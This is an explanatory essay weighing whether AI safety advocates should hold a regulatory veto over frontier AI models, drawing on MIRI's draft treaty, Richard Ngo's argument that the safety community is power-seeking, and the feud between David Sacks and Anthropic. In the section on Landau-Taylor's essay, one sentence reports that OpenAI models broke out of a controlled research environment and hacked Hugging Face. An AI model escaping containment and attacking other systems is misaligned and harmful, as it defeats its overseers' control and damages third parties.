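# Should AI safety advocates be trusted with a regulatory veto over the AI industry?

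## Who the advocates are and what a regulatory veto is

AI safety advocates are people and groups who campaign for policy to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Some want a public body to have a regulatory veto, the power to stop a company from training a dangerous AI model, releasing it, or keeping it in use. The veto would apply mainly to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a handful of companies build. Critics argue that a small, like-minded and unelected group would end up holding the veto, and with it decisive influence over the economy and society.

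The dispute is several years old, but in September 2026 it reached the top of US politics. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, and Sam Altman, head of its rival OpenAI, both endorsed a coordinated slowdown, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*. President Trump rejected the idea. His officials attacked effective altruism, a movement with many members in AI safety; the Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", according to Forlini (2026) in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), a partisan piece from the Foundation for Freedom Online, bluntly accuses "ostensibly neutral experts" of using government ties and media pressure to "insert themselves as overseers".

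The complaint about unelected power also applies to AI executives. Austin (2026) writes in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that nobody elected Altman to decide how much risk the public should bear, and cites polls in which 57% of Americans favour immediate federal regulation and 63% favour a pause in AI development and data centre construction.

### Who counts as an advocate

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning. Forlini traces it to a charitable-giving pledge that two Oxford philosophers launched in 2009. The movement funded and staffed much early AI safety work, and many adherents took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People from the same circles also went into government. *A guide to the AI tribes* names Paul Christiano, who went on to head safety at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US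 Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models.

Effective altruism and the cause of AI safety have since become less closely tied. On 16 September 2026, twenty organisations asked the Senate for binding federal safety standards in a letter on the website of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group (ARI, 2026). The signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Cause, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, none of them an offshoot of effective altruism. Some people who want AI stopped regard the movement as an obstacle. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to the AI companies to restrain them.

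Company leaders also belong on the list of advocates, although a veto would bind their own firms. Amodei has proposed that frontier companies give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices and badges, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to it. Many people suspect these leaders' motives. In response, Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance of human extinction, or of something similarly permanent and severe, at 10% or higher. This result is good evidence that the worry extends well beyond the companies and their friends, but not that those researchers want a veto, since it concerns the danger rather than what to do about it.

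### From publishing rules to a worldwide halt

Advocates differ widely on the remedy. The mildest demand is transparency. Encode AI, for example, co-sponsored SB 53, the 2025 California law that makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In a press release, Encode AI (2025) praised the bill's "trust-but-verify" approach. Transparency is among the most widely supported ideas in the field, as Helen Toner of Georgetown University said in a comment that eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53* repeated.

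The twenty groups that wrote to the Senate went further. They asked for mandatory independent audits and for standards set by the government rather than the companies, but they did not ask for licensing.

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014, wants something like a regulatory veto. In *FLI response to CAIS Statement on AI Risk* (2023), the institute called for a licensing regime in which developers of the most powerful systems must prove them fit for use, with audits before large training runs. Its president, Anthony Aguirre, was still asking for a pre-release review "with real teeth" in May 2026, in a statement that Hardin (2026) published as *White House working group on AI*. Aguirre cited aviation, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power as comparisons.

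Of these advocates, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants the strictest policy, an international halt. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a draft treaty under which the United States and China, and later other states, would ban the development of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability) and police the chips needed to build it.

A single organisation may hold two or three of these policy positions. Encode, then called Encode Justice, signed a letter with the Future of Life Institute in favour of AI licensing. The institute also hosts a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

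Advocates have real disagreements. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, divides the field into people who want their own side to reach superintelligence first and safely, and people who want nobody to race. Tegmark invited the head of every US frontier company to sign the prohibition statement, and none did. Several readers who take the risk seriously objected to the division. One, from OpenAI, argued that superintelligence has no agreed definition and that a ban would make the work less safe by driving it into secrecy. Another wanted global coordination, with the more responsible companies continuing in the meantime.

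Advocates have used even the word "pause" for incompatible plans. In 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause on new giant models. When organisers later staged a debate on pausing AI, they could not find one participant to defend that request, and *Pause For Thought* describes the letter as a compromise that "nobody really supported". Advocates also disagree about tactics. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* contrasts those who work quietly in laboratories, ministries and think tanks with groups such as PauseAI that hold street protests, and quotes insiders who fear that a popular movement would muddle the policy.

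"Like-minded" is only partly a fair description of AI safety advocates. They share the premise that AI might threaten human survival, which much of the public has only recently begun to consider, but they disagree widely about what should follow from it. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 safety experts from 2023 and early 2024. All of them already accepted the premise, and eight thought their own field too insular. Three wanted to slow AI development in some way, at least one opposed doing so, and some counted the campaign for a pause among the movement's mistakes.

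### The forms a veto can take

The term comes from the study of drug regulation. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes the system of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as mandatory testing combined with a "regulatory veto". A firm must run tests, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether it may proceed. A firm that needs approval will test in the way the regulator prefers, and will test more than it otherwise would, because the regulator's standard is higher than its own. Most of the cost comes from the tests and little from the decision. Counting refusals therefore understates a veto's effect, because much of that effect comes before any refusal.

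Release approval, or licensing, is the form closest to that arrangement. A company may not release an AI model until an authority approves it. If the authority is slow, short of staff or undecided, the model stays off the market.

A halt order has the opposite default, in which a company can keep developing or using a model until the authority acts. The authority therefore has to find any problem in time. *New AI safety treaty paper out* summarises one such scheme, in which an international network of government AI safety institutes would audit large projects and could pause any that posed unacceptable risks. A halt order is also little use once a company has published a model's files for anyone to download.

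Limits on training apply earliest, before anyone knows what the finished model can do, so they usually use computing power as a proxy for danger. MIRI's draft would prohibit training above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require inspection of runs above 10²². Training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took more than ten times the proposed maximum. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes restricting access to computing power to achieve the same end. Amodei has recently suggested limiting the speed at which AI can legally be used to build the next AI, and Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of this "speed limit" internally, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026).

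Officials can also use informal pressure. They ask a company to hold a model back, and it agrees even though no statute requires it to, perhaps because the same government is its customer or could create problems for it. In practice this can stop a model as effectively as refusing a licence, but it leaves no formal order for a court to review.

A voluntary pledge is weaker still. On 29 September 2026, AI executives and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen (2026) notes in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the commitment left audits to the companies' own boards and gave no public authority the right to receive reports or impose penalties. Nobody formally gained a veto, but the president may have gained one in practice, depending on what companies think would happen if they displeased him.

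A duty to publish or report differs from all of these because the company can comply in full and carry on. Under SB 53, for example, a developer could discover a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use and not be required to do anything about it, as ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out. The law does hold companies to the safety plans they publish, but the companies write those plans and can quickly drop a promise by publishing a new version. Late amendments also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Disclosure may still lead to a halt if it alarms someone with the power to order one.

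### Three questions that get mixed together

The debate involves three separate questions: whether anyone should hold a veto over AI models, who should hold it, and whether the people who campaigned for it should be among the holders. A person can consistently support a veto but oppose giving those campaigners a share in it.

Some critics reject a regulatory veto no matter who holds it. Adam Thierer does so in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where he treats calls to manage AI centrally as the latest version of a demand made in every technological revolution. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues more narrowly that compulsory approval looks like prior restraint because AI models produce speech. Prior restraint is a government ban on expression before it happens, which the US Constitution mostly forbids.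 The essay accepts voluntary testing and "rapid response to concrete threats", and such a response might include something close to a halt order.

Others think the power is plainly needed but disagree about who should hold it. Freese (2026) wants the authority to sit with somebody outside the race, and writes in *The Pause Button Nobody Owns* that a brake only the driver controls "is not much of a brake". *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, an online supplement to the MIRI book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, agrees at least about the companies. It advises governments to give laboratory heads no sway and to consult independent researchers and experts on chips, data centres and foreign compliance. Opponents of a veto tend to pass over the fact that, without a public veto, the company decides alone. The Future of Life Institute made the same point about Mythos, an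 Anthropic model with dangerous hacking abilities. In the notes that Hardin published alongside Aguirre's statement, it observed that only the company's own choice kept the model from wide release.

Faine Greenwood wants AI to be regulated, but without the safety advocates' involvement. In *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, Greenwood (2026) offers as a model the rules for drones, which came out of a long, dull process run by aviation engineers and safety specialists. Greenwood argues that AI safety people lack that sort of expertise and dwell on exotic dangers. Some advocates partly concede this. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which MIRI wrote after members of Congress and others asked it for concrete proposals, says, "We are not policy experts."

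Both camps gain from blurring the question of whether to create an oversight role with the question of who should fill it. Foundation for Freedom Online attacks a plan to place outside evaluators inside AI companies partly by citing one evaluator's views on open borders. That objection concerns whom to appoint and doesn't weaken the case for having evaluators. Advocates do something similar when they cite polls in favour of regulation. Majority support for federal rules doesn't imply support for any particular set of regulators, still less for the people who lobbied for the rules.

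### Five questions to put to any veto

It is easier to discuss whether to trust advocates with a veto when the arrangement is specific. Five questions are enough to describe one: who holds the veto, how they were chosen, what they can stop, who can overrule them, and what happened. The same questions apply to a company board, a federal agency, a private auditor and a bill that never passed.

MIRI's draft treaty is a useful test case because it specifies most of how a veto would work. A new Coalition Technical Body would hold the everyday power. It could pause a training run it found alarming, and any run above the monitoring threshold would first need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would oversee the body and appoint its Director-General. The officials would therefore owe their posts to two governments,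 and China's holds no competitive national elections. They could stop large training runs, sales of advanced chips and some kinds of research. Either government could veto the technical body's decisions, and a state could leave the treaty on twelve months' notice.

This arrangement gives no seat to MIRI or any other advocacy group, which counts against the simplest version of the charge that advocates are seeking power. It does give considerable discretion to one appointed official, the Director-General, who could change key thresholds alone in an emergency. The change would stand for up to thirty days before the council had to approve it.

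MIRI published the full text of the draft in November 2025 and does not expect governments to adopt it without groundwork. Until somebody holds the power it describes and uses it, one can only guess how its inspectors would behave under pressure and whether the two governments would overrule them for good reasons or bad ones.

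## The argument that safety advocates are seeking decisive power

The accusation that safety advocates are reaching for too much power comes from venture capitalists, from a US cabinet secretary and from people inside the field. Few of them set it out step by step, but the steps would be these:

1. AI will run through the whole economy.
2. Whoever can block AI therefore has decisive influence over society.
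3. Safety advocates are seeking that power.
4. Nobody chose them.
5. So nobody should trust them with it.

### How much a veto would decide

Many advocates hold the first premise at least as firmly as their critics. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who backs AI companies, wrote in a June 2023 essay published by his firm, a16z, that AI will probably be "the control layer for everything in the world". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, expects the technology to go further than almost anyone thinks. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas is more cautious. Clark (2025) reports in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* that the bank's baseline is for AI to add a few fractions of a percentage point to GDP, with limitless abundance and human extinction as outlying scenarios. The premise is therefore a forecast, and those who expect the most from AI have the most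 reason to fear a veto.

Some evidence supports the second premise. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, relays a Financial Times story that the British government is assessing how losing access to the best American models would harm consumers and businesses. A temporary US restriction on foreign access to one Anthropic model in June 2026 helped prompt the review. Officials worried that even a short delay in access could hurt productivity and leave British firms more exposed to AI-assisted hacking.

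Access to frontier models already matters to a national economy, but it doesn't follow that whoever controls access controls society. An authority that can only refuse new models cannot tell a company what to build, whom to sell to or what to charge, and the older models stay in use. However, it could use its veto to bargain, because a company with billions of dollars sunk in an unreleased model will agree to a lot to get it out, including conditions that have little to do with safety.

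How decisive a veto is therefore depends on its terms. An authority would have close to decisive power if it could cite grounds as loose as "the public interest" to withdraw models that hospitals and banks already depend on, and nobody could quickly reverse the decision. It would have much less if it could only delay new models, had to base the delay on a short list of dangers, and had to defend it in court.

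### Ngo's case that the safety community seeks power

The most careful argument for the third premise came from within the field. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Richard Ngo (2024) called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it "tends to take actions which significantly increase its power". The definition deliberately leaves out motives, and Ngo did not accuse anyone of selfishness or even of choosing the wrong strategy. But outsiders cannot inspect motives, so to them a sincere group gathering power for good reasons looks much the same as a self-interested one.

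Ngo's examples were mostly ordinary activities. The community tries to raise a lot of money and to gain influence inside governments and companies. It tries to control how AI systems acquire their values. It favours people who already worry about AI risk for jobs and grants, and it recruits students, some still at school. It also tries to prevent the release of some research and of the weights of trained models.

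Ngo granted that nobody gets anything done without seeking some power, but claimed that the safety community seeks it more than most other advocacy groups do. The first reason Ngo gave is that the community's members tend to be consequentialists, people who judge actions by their results, and power is an obvious means to almost any result. People who think more in terms of duties or character are more likely to find the pursuit of power distasteful. The second is urgency, since many in the community believe that the rest of the world will act too late and that somebody must have a central plan. The third is that the community focuses on elites who share the same motivations, partly because it is young, the risks are abstract, and its founders set the pattern.

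Ngo then predicted a backlash, arguing that societies defend themselves against groups that seem to be gathering power, whatever reasons those groups give. People judge a policy by who would gain power from it, which Ngo thought sensible because arguments are often excuses made up afterwards. Signs of a backlash already visible in 2024 included public criticism of companies that withheld models, of billionaire philanthropy, and of whose values AI would follow, as well as conspiratorial journalism and a new movement for faster, open AI development. Ngo expected the backlash to get worse as control of AI became more valuable and attracted people who are extremely good at winning power struggles.

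The post recommended putting more weight on legitimacy and competence. Legitimacy meant informing the public and building mechanisms to prevent power from concentrating, even after very capable AI arrives. Competence meant caring less about whether decision-makers already worry about AI and more about whether they handle confusing, stressful situations well, since the worry would spread anyway as the technology improved. Ngo later added a point that may matter more than either. People who think it is their job to *ensure* that AI goes well will try to control others, because others might spoil the plan. The attempt backfires, which makes them worry more and seek more control.

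None of this was specifically about licensing, but Ngo made the connection in the discussion that followed. Ngo wrote that most proposals for AI safety regulation are structurally power-seeking because, explicitly or not, they would make safety people the arbiters of which models are allowed. That is a fair point even about schemes like MIRI's draft treaty, which reserves no seat for its drafters. A government that sets up an authority to look for catastrophic risks will want staff who understand those risks, and at present many such people come from the same circles as the drafters.

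### What Ngo's readers said

Several readers first objected that Ngo worked at OpenAI, which the original version of the post did not mention. Ngo added a disclosure after they complained. One reader pointed out that OpenAI was itself trying to acquire far more power than any company before it, and that much of the "power-seeking" in the post amounted to people trying to stop OpenAI. Another compared Ngo to a tobacco company employee advising health campaigners. The advice might be good, but the campaigners should know where it came from. Ngo had said that AI companies seek power too, but had left them aside because the public already knows this and discounts for it. That answer is somewhat too quick, because public suspicion of a company doesn't remove any of its power. Ngo's employer is a reason to check the argument carefully, but the argument doesn't depend on taking Ngo's word for anything.

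The comparison with other movements is the weakest part of the argument. One reader questioned whether environmental organisations such as the Sierra Club and the Club of Rome sought influence any less. The reader noted that environmentalists had parties in some 90 countries, belonged to five governing coalitions, and had spent more than $30 million on lobbying in 2023, against roughly $2 million for AI safety. They also had their own consequentialists, deadlines and elite clubs, the reader said. Others replied that the scale of the ambition mattered more than the budget. Ngo conceded that movements are hard to rank and added rapid growth to the features that distinguish AI safety. Nobody in the exchange had measured power-seeking, so the claim that AI safety is unusual remains an impression. The prediction of a backlash doesn't depend on that claim, because a movement can alarm people without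 being the most power-seeking.

A different objection was that asking a government to stop dangerous AI gives the person who asks almost no power. On this view, MIRI is like someone who drafts the plan for an agency that other people will run. Some readers replied that MIRI, under an earlier name, had once planned to build the decisive AI itself. MIRI gave up that plan long ago, and it would be unfair to judge a treaty proposal by it, but the history helps explain why some people doubt that MIRI seeks so little power. The third premise combines two separate claims. Advocates plainly seek influence over whether a veto exists, but only some of them seek to hold it themselves.

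People also disagreed about who had caused the backlash. Ngo argued that the safety community's hostility to openly released models had done much to turn effective accelerationism, until then mostly anonymous enthusiasts for rapid technological progress, into an organised political force. Ngo warned that this could lead to a Trump White House strongly opposed to AI regulation. The administration that took office in 2025 did back a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but that doesn't prove the safety community's hostility was the cause. As one reader said, people who want AI as fast as possible would have fought any rule that slowed it, however politely its proponents had behaved.

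One reply, from Will Aldred, comes very close to what critics fear. He suggested that, besides seeking legitimacy and competence, the community could become better at winning power struggles, and he thought this was worth pursuing to some degree even though it would be uncooperative.

### "Nobody chose them"

The fourth premise is accurate, since no electorate chose the staff of MIRI or the Future of Life Institute. But campaigners don't need a mandate to campaign, and most people who hold public powers in a democracy are appointed. The lack of a mandate begins to matter when an advocate holds a power that nobody with a mandate gave them or can take away.

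Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, made this complaint against Anthropic in February 2026. In a statement reproduced in the forum post *Department of War*, he accused the company of hiding behind effective altruism while trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and said that "unelected tech executives" would not decide the fate of the armed forces. The dispute was about terms of use rather than regulation. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) says the company had asked for two exceptions to lawful military use of its models: mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

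The outcome also bears on the second premise. Hegseth moved to cut Anthropic off from military business, and within hours OpenAI had struck its own deal, according to Semafor's *Hours after Pentagon bans Anthropic, OpenAI strikes defense deal*. One supplier's refusal is a weak veto when another supplier will sell, whereas a public authority's refusal binds every supplier.

### Bad motives: bootleggers, Baptists and David Sacks

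Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion would still need a reason not to trust advocates with decisive power. Critics offer three, often together: advocates have bad motives, they have bad judgement, and the power would be too great even for good people. Each needs different evidence, and showing that an advocate is sincere answers only the first.

That complaint usually borrows from the economist Bruce Yandle. In 1976 Yandle joined a US government council that reviewed proposed regulations. He hoped to teach regulators some economics, and was surprised that industry representatives sometimes feared he would get rid of costly rules. His 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists* explained this with the laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for the laws openly. Bootleggers supported them too, because customers who couldn't go to a bar would buy from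 them. Regulators were content because the rule was easy to administer. Yandle later called the theory "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*.

Andreessen applied Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists to AI. In this version, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI may kill everyone, the bootleggers want regulation that shields them from competition, and the bootleggers win. Andreessen's example was the Dodd-Frank Act, the US banking law of 2010. Reformers wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail", but those banks are now much larger. Andreessen also went further than Yandle, saying that anyone who earns a salary or a grant for spreading alarm about AI is probably a bootlegger.

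That extension doesn't work well, because Yandle's bootlegger profits from the law, whereas a researcher on a grant profits, at most, from public concern. If being paid for one's side of an argument made someone a bootlegger, an investor in AI companies who argues against regulating them would be one too. Andreessen also likens the movement to an apocalyptic cult, which is hard to reconcile with the number of academic AI researchers who share the worry.

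The part that Andreessen took directly from Yandle is stronger, and it was the basis of the best-known attack on Anthropic. On 13 October 2025 Clark published a speech in which he described advanced AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" and admitted to being "deeply afraid". The next day David Sacks, who was then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks also held the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy", which he said was hurting startups, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

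Clark replied on X that working with startups had changed Anthropic's views on regulation and persuaded it that a federal standard mattered. He added that the company would "love" to work with the administration. A week later Amodei wrote that AI should be a matter of "policy over politics", according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). Like any statement, these replies could not prove good faith.

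The demands in the speech were modest. Clark wanted the public to force AI companies to publish what they know about jobs, mental health and misbehaving systems, and said the rest of the world "deserves" a vote. A suspicious reader could point to another passage, where Clark said that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things".

Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* found little evidence that one company was behind the wave of state laws. Anthropic had endorsed California's new safety law, but OpenAI also said it was "pleased" with the law, and Meta called it a step in the right direction. Anthropic spent $910,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, while Silicon Valley firms had put more than $100 million into political groups that promote AI. Sacks had interests as well, having co-founded a venture capital firm that had just backed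 an AI startup serving federal contractors, although he and the firm said they had sold much of their AI holdings. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) asked whether both sides were being hypocritical, Sacks for alleging regulatory capture while coming from Silicon Valley money, and Anthropic for saying it fears AI while raising billions to build it.

The quarrel resumed in August 2026, after an investor, Gavin Baker, criticised Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts and Sacks repeated the charge of regulatory capture. Kahn reports that Amodei responded that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow the frontier companies and favour smaller ones, for instance by exempting firms below a certain revenue or training budget. This is a better defence than a claim of sincerity because anyone can check it by reading a bill, but it is incomplete. An exemption protects a small startup, whereas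 a well-funded newcomer that reaches the frontier would lose it and face the full burden with less experience of regulators than the incumbents have. Sacks, who had left his White House job by then, replied to Amodei's post with a different objection, that a "DMV for AI", after the US offices that issue driving licences, would create long queues of models awaiting approval and handicap the United States against China.

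Some supporters of regulation also suspect capture. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which wants AI regulated, thinks company leaders have realised they can no longer oppose every rule and are instead trying to put themselves "in the driver's seat", according to the institute's *AI giants go on charm offensive to avert public backlash*.

After years of covering corporate claims, Albergotti (2025) concludes in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". This is only a reporter's impression, though an informed one. Their sincerity also matters less than it seems to, because in Yandle's story the Baptists are sincere and the bootleggers still profit. It is more useful to ask whom a proposed veto's rules would protect from competition, which one can answer without knowing anyone's motives.

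### Bad judgement: Landau-Taylor's essay

The complaint about judgement is more damaging. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an essay for Palladium magazine, accepts that the coalition is good at gaining power but denies that it would use that power well. Holden Karnofsky had helped direct billions of dollars in donations, including hundreds of millions for AI research and regulation, and his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic. Jason Matheny, a longtime effective altruist, led the RAND Corporation, a think tank with close ties to the US security establishment. Other members had found jobs in government. Landau-Taylor finds this unsurprising, since organised young ideologues who work at gaining power for decades often succeed.

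The argument relies mainly on the movement's record. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, met its founder at an event held by MIRI's predecessor. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference and helped found OpenAI months later. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. People who feared a race to build powerful AI helped start one. Landau-Taylor says this was foreseeable, and recalls asking two of the movement's leaders in 2013 whether their warnings might inspire people to build the technology faster. Both thought it entirely plausible, and neither argued that the benefits would outweigh the risk.

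Landau-Taylor adds that the coalition has no agreed policy beyond slowing AI down and is not especially fit to rule. Members of the Rationalist community, an online movement devoted to better reasoning, once hoped that mental training would make them unusually competent, but had dropped the idea by about 2017. Effective altruists thought themselves unusually benevolent until Sam Bankman-Fried, one of their largest donors, was arrested for fraud in 2022. He also argues that delay would not help, because American institutions are getting worse, and that slowing AI down makes sense only if "you plan to take power personally, and need more time to do it."

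The record counts against the movement's foresight. It is harder to say how much the movement accelerated AI, since nobody knows who would have built these companies without it, and the essay's claim that advocates caused the fate they feared goes further than the evidence. The remark about delay overlooks a simpler reason for it. If research on controlling AI lags behind research on making it more powerful, slowing down capability work gives control research time to catch up, even if the government learns nothing in the meantime. The advocates' lack of an agreed policy is also evidence against a coordinated bid for power.

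Events have weakened the essay's confident claim that there was no reason to expect superintelligence soon and hence no urgency. Kahn notes that in July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, and that OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks. Landau-Taylor did better in predicting that a government convinced of AI's importance would want it for its armed forces. Hegseth demanded unrestricted access for every lawful purpose. In May 2026 the White House considered vetting models before release, and one option was to put intelligence and cyber officials in charge, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026). If safety advocates persuade a state to take control of AI, it may give that control to someone else.

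Ngo and a reader, Lukas Gloor, disagreed about the same question of competence. Gloor thought that failing to take AI risk seriously was evidence of poor judgement, and stronger evidence each year. Ngo replied that people who do take it seriously often lack the ability to operate well in complex, fast-moving situations, because that talent seldom goes together with a talent for taking very abstract ideas seriously. An authority deciding whether to halt a model would need both talents, which is a stronger reason to give it a mixed membership than to keep advocates out.

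### Too much power even for good people

The remaining complaint is about concentrated power, whoever holds it. Sacks said that Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks's own side thinks it is "too powerful to centralize". Andreessen had earlier warned that once a framework exists for restricting even terrible content, agencies and pressure groups demand ever wider restrictions. That warning was about rules on what AI may say, and the "small and isolated coterie" in Andreessen's essay was a group of would-be censors, so the passage is not direct evidence about a safety veto. But the same worry applies to a veto, because a careful first director may be succeeded by a careless one with the same powers.

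Kahn thinks Sacks offers a false choice. San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them, and most people are glad that the state licenses drivers. These examples show that regulation doesn't have to destroy competition. They are less reassuring about concentrated power, because a restaurant inspector can't delay a technology that every other industry may come to depend on.

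This complaint applies more widely than the other two, which makes it less useful against advocates in particular. If the power is too great for good people, it is also too great for a president, a general or a company founder. The complaint supports limiting a veto to narrow grounds and short periods, with a right of appeal, whoever holds it.

### Someone already decides

Defenders of a veto reply that somebody is already making these decisions, mostly the heads of AI companies. In a November 2025 television interview, Amodei said he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies and a few people were making them. When the interviewer asked who had elected him and Altman, Amodei answered, "No one. Honestly, no one," as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*. Amodei has also acknowledged an "incredible amount of commercial pressure". On this view, the question is whether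 a public body that includes some safety advocates deserves more trust than the people who decide now, rather than whether advocates deserve trust in the abstract. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* turns the accusation against the companies, arguing that they should not have "veto power" over efforts to stop them.

The reply works against anyone who treats "nobody chose them" as a reason to leave things alone, because nobody chose the executives either. It also exposes a weakness in the idea that competition keeps the companies in check. Competition limits the power of a company that refuses to supply something, as Anthropic's dispute with Hegseth showed, but it does nothing to prevent a release. If four companies hold back a dangerous model and a fifth releases one, the four have achieved very little by being cautious, and pressure from rivals makes the fifth more likely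 to go ahead. A public veto is the obvious remedy, and the case for one is strongest where the harm would be irreversible and would fall on people who never dealt with the company.

But this reply doesn't show that advocates would be good guardians, even if executives are poor ones. There are also other options. A legislature could set the limits itself, courts could make companies pay for harm, or an ordinary agency could do the work with few advocates on its staff. The premise that executives decide alone is also becoming outdated, since the US government has restricted one company's model and considered vetting the rest. And when a regulator wrongly refuses permission, no competing regulator can correct the mistake, whereas a customer whom one company turns away can try another.

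Anthropic complicates the comparison further because its executives are also safety advocates. Someone who distrusts Amodei's judgement would gain little if the decision passed from Anthropic to a public body run by his former colleagues, unless an outsider could overrule them.

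## Advocating a policy, joining a government and running for office

Writing an essay, attending a lobbying meeting and holding a government job give a person very different amounts of power, though critics who say that safety advocates want power often treat them as parts of one campaign. Someone who briefs a legislator can't decide anything alone, but the head of an agency may decide a great deal, and different people can remove each of them.

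### Arguing, briefing and drafting

Anyone can argue for a veto in public, and everyone else is free to ignore them. Campaigners also choose what to ask for. Design It For Us' petition *Tell Congress* asks for a law giving regulators "the authority to block dangerous models", which is more than the youth group requested when it signed the September letter to the Senate. An employer can take away a campaigner's platform, though nobody can remove a person from public debate. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, parted ways with John Sherman just over two weeks after hiring him to run public engagement. Clips had surfaced in which Sherman told podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. He later said he regretted the wording, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

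ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, lobbies lawmakers directly. It advertises to the public, cold-emails politicians, and explains the danger to those who agree to meet. Alfour (2026) reports in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* that the group briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and that 112 have backed its campaign for binding regulation. Policy experts had warned that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction, and some had recommended focusing on current issues.

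Alfour devised the plan, so these are the campaign's own figures. By its count, about three in four of the lawmakers it met were willing to help, but politicians who answer a cold email about superintelligence are probably more open to the subject than those who don't. The House of Commons alone has 650 members. Backing the campaign also commits a lawmaker to very little, since it doesn't settle what the rules should say or who should enforce them, and a supporter can drop out with almost no consequences. Alfour thinks most politicians have never heard of the danger. If so, the first group to explain it has unusual influence over how they understand it, so critics have good reason to ask for meetings of their own.

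Drafting the text of a law gives an advocate more influence. The first draft sets the definitions and thresholds and names the enforcer, and busy legislators may leave much of it unchanged. But the drafter can't enact the bill or prevent changes to it. Late amendments weakened the penalties in SB 53, the California law that Encode co-sponsored. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter predecessor, SB 1047, in 2024.

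### Jobs inside government

A quieter way to gain influence is to help like-minded people get jobs on legislators' staffs. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the foundation that had earlier given money to OpenAI, was funding AI policy fellows in Congress. A fellow cannot vote, and the member of Congress they work for can end the placement. But a fellow may have influence in ways constituents rarely hear about, such as by choosing which experts get a meeting, summarising a bill the night before a hearing, or suggesting a phrase that ends up in an amendment.

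Outside funders pay for many fellows in Washington, and scientific societies have sponsored them for decades, so the practice is not sinister in itself. It becomes more worrying as one donor with firm views about AI risk pays for a larger share of Congress's AI expertise. A legislator who relies on one subsidised adviser, rather than hearing advisers from different backgrounds argue, may not realise that the advice is disputed.

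The movement has also lost trust by working quietly. Transformer blames years of closed-door policymaking for suspicion on all sides. It cites a former Biden official who said Silicon Valley sees effective altruists as nearly as left-wing as Senator Elizabeth Warren, while the left in Washington thinks they are "the devil".

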